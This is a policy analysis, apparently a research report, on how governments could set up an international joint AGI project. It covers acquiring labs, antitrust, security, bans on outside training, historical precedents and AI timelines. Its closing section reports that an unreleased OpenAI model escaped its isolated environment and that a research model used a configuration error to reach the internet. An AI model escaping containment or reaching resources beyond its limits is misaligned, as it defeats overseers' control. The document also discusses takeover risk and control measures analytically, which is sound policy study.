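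Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026. At that price, half the company would have cost $190 billion, and the whole would have cost as much as about 8.6 gigawatts of new AI data centres, roughly seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. The industry changes so fast that this valuation is already old, and it is more useful as a guide to scale than as a current price. Belfield wrote in 2024 that buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars.

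The price also depends heavily on the date of purchase. Dolan notes that Intel's value rose fivefold in the ten months after the government bought its stake. That 10% stake had been worth $10 billion, so the price of the whole company rose from about $100 billion to $500 billion.

Governments would change the price of the labs by announcing a joint project. If they promised to buy the labs at market value, investors might bid up the shares. If they first restricted private frontier training, the shares would fall, and the owners would probably sue for the earlier value. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes nationalizing the companies only if they fail in the financial markets. They might be cheap then, but governments can't plan an international project around a crash whose date they can't predict, and many of the researchers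 might already have left.

Small voluntary stakes are more likely for now. Dolan describes preliminary talks in 2026 between American officials and representatives of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about giving the government shares. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5% stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Such a stake could give the public some of the profits but would not let the government assign OpenAI's researchers to a joint project.

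Compulsory powers are also limited as a tool for an international project because they belong to one country. If the United States bought or seized a lab, its allies would still have to persuade the US government to share it. The allies would be in a stronger position if they agreed on joint ownership before the purchase and paid part of the price.

### Closing the labs and rehiring their staff

Governments could also close the frontier labs and let the joint project hire their staff. MAGIC implies something like this, because it would outlaw frontier development elsewhere and select its own researchers. The legal basis would be the treaty and the national laws implementing it.

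The project might save money by not buying any companies, but their owners could still demand compensation for lost business. The project could lease data centres that the labs no longer needed and offer jobs to the people it wanted most. It would start without any existing weights or code unless it bought them separately, and somebody would have to guard or delete the labs' old models.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative argues that some researchers left DeepMind for OpenAI, and later OpenAI for Anthropic, because they thought the new organisation had a better mission. It hopes that a democratic, international lab would attract researchers for the same reason if it paid market salaries. These moves are encouraging for recruitment, but those researchers chose when to leave and whom to work with. If a lab were forced to close, some of its researchers might prefer to retire or move to a country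 outside the project, taking their knowledge with them.

The project could reduce these losses by making job offers before the closure date and hiring whole teams. It could also complete security checks while people were still in their old jobs. The labs would have to cooperate with an organisation that was about to put them out of business, so governments might need to pay them for their help.

### Antitrust law

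Rival companies might break antitrust law if they pooled their researchers or agreed to slow down together, so Brundage suspects they would need special permission.

The Defense Production Act could help bring companies into the project, because it lets the US government organise voluntary agreements between them. President Trump used this provision for munitions makers in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that this allowed companies to collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive.

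The arrangement took about nine months to prepare. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, had been working on it since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. It was meant to let companies discuss shared supply problems, a much narrower purpose than developing a product together. AI companies would therefore need broader terms, and perhaps more time. Officials could prepare an agreement while governments were still negotiating the treaty, so getting permission need not delay the project's start.

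Mergers would raise more questions, because the United States can only promise not to enforce its own law. Competition authorities in other countries might still object if AGI Corp bought a lab with customers there. Some of the governments most likely to object would be future members of the project, and they could approve the mergers as part of the agreement to join.

### Keeping the staff

AI companies pay many of their employees largely in shares, so a cash buy-out could make researchers rich enough to leave just when the project most needed them. The buyer could hold back part of the money and pay it over several years to those who stayed. Contracting with the companies instead avoids the problem, because nobody has to sell them.

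Strict security might drive away more people than a change of owner would. Belfield writes that at the two highest levels on RAND's security scale, staff might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or the usual office software. They might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and investigators would ask about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences. He expects these rules to hurt recruitment and slow research.

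MacAskill thinks people would accept such rules more readily from an international project than from a purely American one. Some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for their government, and foreign researchers might not want to help the United States dominate everyone else. This is plausible, but no one has tested it on people who already have comfortable jobs at private labs.

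Many foreign researchers could not get security clearance. Belfield writes that many government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to have no close friends or relatives in hostile states. A lab could therefore lose important people when it joined the project, even if none of them wanted to leave. American companies are not allowed to exclude non-citizens unless the government requires it, so they can't easily prepare by changing whom they hire in advance.

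Countries in a coalition could solve part of this problem by accepting each other's security clearances. Five of MacAskill's nine founding countries already share intelligence, and all nine could agree on common checks before the project started. Citizens of other countries could work on public models and less sensitive safety research. Moving them to that work would not help if one of them was the only person who understood an important part of the training system, so each lab would need to find such people early and either have them teach a colleague or get them an exception.

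Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, who gave secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, was a German refugee with British citizenship, and several other spies in that project were Americans. The joint AI project would have to limit what any one person could copy, as well as check where people came from.

### Companies that are not chosen

A lab that loses the contract has good reasons to fight the whole project. Under MacAskill's treaty, one company could receive the largest training budget in history while its competitors needed permission for their own biggest training runs. Those competitors could lobby parliaments not to ratify the treaty, or go to court. If any one ally could block the choice of lab, they would need to persuade only one.

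The founders could hire several labs, which MacAskill's plan allows. Brundage suspects that the companies know different technical secrets, which is a good argument for hiring more than one. But each extra contractor gives more people access to the project's models, and the companies may try to learn from each other without sharing their own methods. Splitting the work, as the Joint Strike Fighter programme did, could limit this. For example, one company could do the main training run and another the safety tests.

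Companies that lost out could also receive licences to sell the project's models and so keep their customers. They would earn less than if they had won the race to AGI, but they would no longer have to pay to compete in it. Smaller labs that expected to lose anyway might welcome this, but the leading lab would be much harder to satisfy.

Requiring all the labs to accept the rules before they could bid for the contract could also help, because each would decide while it still had a chance of winning. If the founders chose a contractor first, the losing labs could all refuse the rules.

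Some company leaders might not resist. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Altman has said it might be better if a government project built AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Bostrom mentions that some AI companies have committed to step aside and support a competing AGI project under certain conditions.

A general promise like this leaves room for disagreement about whether a joint project meets the conditions and what support it should get. A company could stop training new models and still refuse to hand over its old ones. Before bidding, the founders could ask each lab to sign a more specific contract that named the event after which it would stop training, the compute and code it would transfer, and the payment its shareholders would receive.

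## When work outside the project would have to stop

A government can end a lab's frontier work without giving any of it to the joint project. If it forbids a company to train new models, the researchers may take other jobs and the data centre may serve other customers. The project could also absorb one lab without stopping work at others, for example by hiring Anthropic as its contractor while OpenAI carried on as before. The founders therefore have to decide both whether to bring each outside programme in and whether to make it stop, and they could make these decisions years apart.

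### Three possible orders

Governments could ban outside frontier work first and build the joint lab later, or start both together. They could also build the lab while outside work continues, and ban that work later or not at all.

The most detailed plan that starts with a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at all mental tasks.

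| Proposal | Order | What would have to stop outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: MIRI draft | Ban first, with a lab perhaps much later | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research on better general methods |
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Both at once, though national bans may come first | Training above a compute cap |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Both at once | Models that only the joint lab may build |
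| Forethought (MacAskill) | Both at once | Unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP |
| Belfield | Lab first | Nothing by law, but outsiders wait longer for the newest chips |
| Brundage | Lab first | Nothing at the start |
| CFG | Lab first | Nothing |

MAGIC's timing is the hardest to determine. Hausenloy and colleagues want its monopoly and a global moratorium to start simultaneously, but they do not set out the laws this would need. Their conclusion only roughly outlines a path, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development would first impose national moratoria, which could lead to a treaty and then to MAGIC. If the treaty took as long as most of the earlier ones, the national moratoria would start years before the lab.

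Members would enforce the moratorium by ordering cloud companies to block training runs above the cap. This made sense in 2023, when almost all AI companies worked with a cloud provider. But SpaceXAI can now train at its own site, Colossus 2, so governments would also need inspectors in private data centres.

Even a treaty that starts the ban and the lab on the same day leaves a gap, because the ban can take effect at once but the lab can't train anything until it has staff and computers. If MAGIC built its own data centre, the gap would be at least 8 to 16 months, and probably longer because of its strict security. MacAskill's project could have a shorter gap because it would hire an existing lab and might lease a site.

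MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP for unapproved training would also affect countries outside the project. They would be "in good standing" if they verifiably kept below the limit and did not attack members. In return, they would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought would have members end all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

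The limit might bind the United States less than its allies. Approving a member's training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it would presumably need only a simple majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States could approve its own runs and block those of allies such as Japan or Germany.

### What the MIRI draft would stop, and when

The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit than MacAskill's. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount the first phase of Colossus 2 could perform in less than three and a half hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

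The draft's main deadline is 120 days after entry into force. By then, each country must find every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, move the chips into declared facilities and give the agreement's technical body a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors on site.

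Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but say moving smaller groups of chips might take longer if the declared facilities needed more room. A new data centre takes at least 8 months to build, so 120 days looks realistic only for countries with enough spare space. The draft also does not specify how many ratifications are required, so it is unclear when the 120 days would begin.

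The draft does not provide for a joint development lab. Its technical body would inspect, set limits and research better ways to monitor chips, but would not develop frontier AI itself. It could allow some larger training runs, for example for self-driving cars or medicine. A joint lab appears only in a discussion of when the halt might end. Possible conditions for ending it include a research field that has been solving AI control problems for years, and a globally monitored development project.

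MIRI's researchers would also ban work on better training methods, because a limit on compute weakens as the methods improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^27 today. MacAskill would not ban this research, so his organisation would have to lower its limit to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP within two years to keep outside models at today's level of capability. His draft lets the organisation change the limit, but companies would probably resist repeated cuts.

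### The dispute over atomic energy in 1946

Governments have argued before about whether to ban a technology first or to control it first. In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had about nine, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, a new Atomic Development Authority would control nuclear production, research and technical information around the world, and would inspect countries for secret work. Once this system was operating, with punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share the rest of its knowledge.

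Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order, starting with a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). Countries would have three months to destroy their bombs and six months to pass laws with severe penalties, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June. Governments would work out international control separately.

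Under the Soviet Union's 1946 proposal, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, objected that there would be no simultaneous inspection or sanctions unless the Security Council approved them, which seemed unlikely. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could have built a bomb in secret and then blocked any punishment.

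Baruch's sequence was just as dangerous for the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have seen its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. The Authority would have decided by majority vote, without a veto. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet position, points out that the United States had the majority. The Americans could have kept finding faults in the control system to put off their own disarmament. If the plan had then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work on its bomb. Even if the plan had succeeded, American scientists would have known how to build bombs again.

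Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. In December he again demanded an early ban, but the Commission adopted a report that made the ban part of a general control treaty, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring a ban on atomic weapons and a control treaty into force on the same day. Western governments refused because they thought the Soviet version of control was too weak. One speaker in a later United Nations debate complained that the Soviet proposals would prohibit the weapons without an effective means of enforcement. Agreeing on the timing was therefore not enough while the two sides disagreed about inspection.

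There may also have been no order that would have worked. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The argument about order may have been partly an excuse. An AI project could face the same difficulty if one government joined the talks mainly to slow down the other.

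### Why each country wants the other to stop first

The same problem arises for AI, and the argument goes like this:

1. A joint project takes time to build and may fail.
2. A country that stops its own frontier work at the start falls behind any country that continues. If the project fails, it has neither a joint lab nor an up-to-date programme of its own.
3. A country that continues until the project is ready gains from every delay, because it gets further ahead and can use its lead to bargain or to leave.
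4. Neither country can be sure that the other has really stopped.
5. Each country therefore wants the other to stop first, and a country that is still working may prefer the project to open late.

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, which is about how long MIRI's researchers think the nearest Chinese company would take to catch up if the United States paused alone. Suppose also that the project takes 24 months to build, and that a country that continues its own work makes one month of progress every month.

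If both stop, or both continue, A is still six months ahead after two years. If only A stops, it ends up 18 months behind. If only B stops, A ends up 30 months ahead. So a country that stops alone loses 24 months relative to the other. That loss matters little if the project succeeds and shares its AI, but a great deal if the project fails.

Suppose the project has a 25% chance of failing and that, if it fails, each country counts every month lost as one point. A country that stops alone then loses an expected 6 points (25% of 24), and the other country gains 6. Suppose also that each country values the extra safety at 10 points if both stop and 5 if only one does. These values are invented. The table compares each outcome with both countries continuing.

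| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A +10, B +10 | A −1, B +11 |
| **A continues** | A +11, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get nothing, although both would prefer to stop together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if the project starts sooner. With a lead time of 16 months, a country that stopped alone would lose 4 points instead of 6. Stopping would then be better whatever the other country did, giving 10 points rather than 9 if the other stopped and 1 rather than 0 if it continued. With these values, the dilemma disappears when the lead time is below 20 months. It also disappears if leaders take the danger more seriously and value the safety at 14 points instead of 10. MIRI's researchers rely mainly on this change of opinion, since they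 believe leaders would accept a halt if they understood the risk of human extinction.

### Ways to make stopping safer

Inspection can help even if it doesn't catch cheating at once. Suppose both countries agree to stop, B secretly continues, and inspectors find out after three months. If A restarts immediately and the project collapses, B has gained 3 points but lost the 10 it would have had if both had stopped. B would benefit from cheating only if it went undetected for more than 10 months.

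This assumes that A can restart. If it has given its researchers and computers to the joint project, it might need another eight months to rebuild its own programme. B would then gain 11 months, which would make cheating worthwhile again. A country that fully absorbs its labs into the project therefore takes a bigger risk than one that only tells them to stop. It could keep a reserve team and some computers, but these would also make it easier to leave the project.

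The MIRI draft requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. The United States or China might refuse. MIRI's researchers mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries. Both would have to be ready before any country wanted to leave.

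Matched reductions would lower the risk during the wind-down. For example, both countries could cut their frontier training by a quarter of its original level every three months, after inspectors had confirmed the previous cut. This would be Brundage's growing contributions in reverse. A country that skipped one cut would gain only about three weeks of progress before the next inspection, but both countries would make 4.5 more months of progress than if they had stopped immediately. After the final cut, a country that returned to full speed could still gain three months of progress before inspectors caught it.

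Equal cuts also preserve the leader's advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap warships and limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan resented its smaller share and left the treaty system in 1936. China might likewise ask the United States to make larger cuts, and the United States would probably refuse to give up its lead.

Stages can also give a country time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider having countries declare sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but would also let a government hide smaller groups of chips. They still favour building up to a full halt in stages, starting with transparency measures, because governments would not accept one today. *A Tentative Draft of a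 Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of their agreement for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

Another remedy is to give access to the project's models to countries that stop their outside work. The project has no model when it starts, so at first its members would have to share their existing ones. In the example, B would immediately gain six months by using A's best model, which might persuade it to stop. But A could cut off remote access if the project failed, when B would need it most. Copies of the weights would protect B better, although B could then train the model further in secret. MacAskill's paid access could also be cut off, so it hardly protects countries if the project fails, although it rewards them if it succeeds.

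### Military programmes

If a ban exempted armed forces, governments could move frontier work into military data centres. But armed forces are the least willing to admit foreign inspectors. The MIRI draft tries to solve this by allowing different checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access. The draft acknowledges that other countries might find this unfair.

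Some sites may never appear on a register. The table shows how hard the MIRI researchers think it is to find hidden chips, and how long those chips would take to break each limit if they ran at 30% of 10^15 operations a second.

| Hidden chips, in H100s | Could others find them? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 10,000 | Probably | 4 days | 11 years |
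| 1,000 | Unclear | 39 days | 106 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 1 year | More than 1,000 years |

A secret military site small enough to escape notice could therefore exceed MIRI's limit within weeks but would have little chance of exceeding MacAskill's. His limit is much easier to enforce, although it allows much more powerful AI. That advantage would shrink as training methods improved and smaller runs became more dangerous.

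MacAskill's draft makes no exception for armed forces, so the Pentagon would need approval for its largest training runs. But the United States would probably control that approval, so the rule might not restrain the Pentagon much. The allies could ask for these runs to count as major decisions, so that at least some allies would have to agree.

### If China stays outside

If China stayed out of MacAskill's project but kept below the limit, it would be entitled to part of the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% is split equally between countries and half by population, so China would get about 1% of all shares if every country qualified. In return, it would have to let others verify that it was staying below the limit while a project under American control tried to build superintelligence. The Soviet Union rejected a similar arrangement for atomic energy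 in 1946.

The threat of losing AI-related trade might not persuade China either. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China has less to lose. The threat would be stronger if it covered the goods that China sells to project members, but carrying it out would be expensive for the members too.

Members would also be exposed if China continued developing frontier AI. Those in MacAskill's project would have the project's own AI, which might stay ahead. Under the MIRI draft, no member would be developing frontier AI, so one large country outside it could eventually overtake them all. The draft would let members respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Military strikes on China would risk nuclear war, so in practice the draft depends on China joining.

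It offers China much better terms than MacAskill does. China and the United States would be the first two members of the governing council. Each would have a veto, but the veto would also cover surprise inspections of suspected secret sites, so each country could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence services and inspectors at declared sites. In the companion version, a council of 15 members would approve these inspections by majority vote. That would make secret work easier to investigate, but China might object to majority voting, as the Soviet Union did.

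### Whether the joint lab should be exempt

A ban that exempts the joint lab may only move the danger into that lab. If nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, the lab's researchers don't either. MIRI's researchers make this argument when they reject joint projects and other alternatives to a halt. They add that safety methods can only be tested on AI too weak to take over, and that the first failure with a stronger one could be irreversible.

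Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for MAGIC contains an implicit reply to this objection. The lab would start with models about as capable as the largest available, GPT-4 in their 2023 example, and try to make provably safe versions. Only then would it increase their capabilities, and it would do so slowly rather than try to build the most powerful AI as quickly as possible. If it could not prove that the models were safe, MAGIC would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which it could do because it would have no legal competitors.

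This deals well with the part of the danger that comes from racing, but it depends on who decides whether a model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof of safety, and they admit that there is little evidence so far for safer designs. Governments that have paid for the lab and closed their own programmes might push it to accept a weaker standard. They could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the tests in advance and letting people outside the lab judge the results.

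The lab's research could also weaken the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model leaked, it might make the largest existing models much more powerful. They therefore propose checking results carefully before sharing them, even with member countries. This protects the ban but gives members less of the access that was supposed to make it worthwhile to stop work outside the project.

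MIRI's researchers and MAGIC's supporters would both stop outside work, and both can imagine a joint lab eventually building advanced AI. They disagree about whether the lab should exist while researchers are still learning how to make AI safe. The founders could open the lab for safety research on existing models and require a separate vote before it trained anything more capable. The lab would then need fewer computers at the start, so the ban on outside work could begin before a frontier-scale data centre was ready.

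## Whether the start-up time fits the forecasts for AI

Many supporters of a joint AI project expect very powerful AI within a few years. Critics can therefore argue that the project would come too late:

1. A joint project takes years to start.
2. AI powerful enough to need joint control will arrive sooner.
3. Nothing will slow AI development in the meantime.
4. A project that starts after such AI exists is of little use.

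If all four premises are true, governments should put their effort into something else. But the start-up time depends on the kind of project they choose, and a late start would harm some of the project's tasks much more than others.

### Three possible schedules

The table gives estimates of when a joint project could begin its first frontier training run if the United States and a few allies had decided in December 2026 to start one. The schedules are only illustrations. Most of the durations come from earlier projects and data centres, and those marked "assumed" are guesses.

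| | New organisation, one step at a time | Interim body with leased computers | Contract with an existing lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force | 51 months, like CERN's convention | 24 months, like Intelsat's interim agreement | 24 months, like Intelsat's interim agreement |
| Computers | 12 months to arrange a site and power (assumed), then 16 to build the first phase | 6 months to lease a site and 12 to secure it (assumed), during the talks | The lab uses the ones it has |
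| Staff and code | 12 months (assumed) | 12 months after signing (assumed) | The lab has them |
| Other steps | None | None | 9 months for antitrust permission, during the talks, then 3 for security checks (assumed) |
| Total | 91 months | 36 months | 27 months |
| Ready to train | July 2034 | December 2029 | March 2029 |

The new organisation is slowest because none of its steps overlap, and its treaty takes more than half of the total time. If the treaty took 71 months, as ITER's did from the start of formal negotiations, the project would be ready in March 2036. With an agreement as quick as Intelsat's, it would be ready in April 2032.

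The interim body saves time only if somebody leases and secures a data centre before the governments sign anything, just as Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite in advance. When the project is ready depends most on how quickly a new team can reach the frontier without the companies' secret methods. If this took two years instead of one, the project would be ready in December 2030.

With a contract, almost all the start-up time goes into the agreement between governments. Intelsat's negotiators started nearly from scratch, but a few willing governments could adapt the Intelsat agreement and might finish in 12 months. The project could then start in March 2028. Even if they needed only six months, it could not start before December 2027, because the antitrust permission would still take nine months, the time the Pentagon needed to prepare a similar arrangement for munitions makers.

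Buying a lab instead of hiring it has become much more expensive. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the stock market launch in November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That is about four times its value in February.

Some conditions would push all three dates back. Brundage wants the highest level of security before members pool their methods, and reaching that level might mean waiting for new chips. MacAskill's rule that half the computers must be outside the United States could delay a full-sized start by up to two years. The first model would also arrive some months after training began, or about five months if the site were as powerful as the first phase of Colossus 2.

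A new organisation would certainly take years to start, and an interim body probably would too. A contract with an existing lab might take little more than a year, but the project would then be mainly that lab with a new customer. No government has yet made the decision to start, and each month of delay pushes every schedule back by a month.

### How soon powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters have different kinds of AI in mind.

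The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is an AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

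They changed their forecasts mainly because of a report from METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers concluded that the company's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

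Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. Their simpler extrapolations now have the superhuman AI researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they adjust their main model to match METR's figure, its median date is February 2027.

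This evidence is hard to check. Anthropic removed the most important data from the public report because competitors could have used it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

Data from other companies suggests slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less of it. METR and Naam could both be right, since they studied different companies and measured different things. A lab's AI might quickly get better test scores while still struggling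 with long, messy projects.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot within one year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's August timelines were only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Then Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That one revision was about as long as the interim body's whole schedule, so governments would be unwise to base their starting date on the newest forecast.

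In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that timelines have become shorter but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. On those figures, a contract ready in March 2028 would have roughly an even chance of being in time. He argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. Governments could meet both conditions by hiring a lab at once and building a permanent organisation more slowly.

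OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This system would carry out larger research projects on its own. The company believes it has already reached an earlier goal, a research "intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But the 2028 date is OpenAI's target for its own work, and the company has commercial reasons to sound confident.

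In July 2026, the combined predictions of users on the website Metaculus put "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The first general AI system must also pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, which takes skill with physical objects that AI research would not require.

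The longest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are forecasters with good records. Together, the experts' figures imply very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said elsewhere that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

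| Forecast | What would arrive | Date | Schedules ready by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | At best a contract agreed within six months |
| OpenAI's target, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A contract agreed within a year |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | A contract agreed within a year |
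| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | The contract and the interim body |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 or 2050 | All three |

Only the AI Futures Project's forecast takes METR's report into account. The Metaculus users and the institute's panel might give earlier dates today.

For a project meant to keep the development of superintelligence under joint control, the most important forecasts are those for automated AI research, because progress could become much faster once that happens. If the short forecasts are right, only a contract has a realistic chance of being ready in time. Even the slowest schedule would finish about 13 years before the date the institute forecasts for AGI.

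According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI safe. He is therefore more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable. If he is right, governments would have more time to start one, but also less reason to do so.

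### How much time the 2026 pauses gained

AI companies did slow down in 2026, though only for weeks at a time.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It did so after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment it was running in, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

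Anthropic chose a longer delay, and says no safety or security incident prompted it. It moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety measures are still not good enough in January. Smaller research projects have continued.

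Outsiders can't easily verify this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company also kept releasing new models during the autumn. But it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so the post accepts that there probably was a delay.

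The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks very substantial because, he says, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is a lot to lose from a lead of a few months, but it is only about 5% of the 27 months that the contract schedule needs, and less than 2% of the new organisation's 91 months.

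Faster research can also make up for such delays. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, a year with a complete six-week stop would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate (46 × 2).

The pauses may help a joint project more by improving security than by delaying AI. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. If governments later hired Anthropic for the project, it would already have done some of the security work.

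Many people in the AI industry want a slower pace. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, which they said the world does not have today. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

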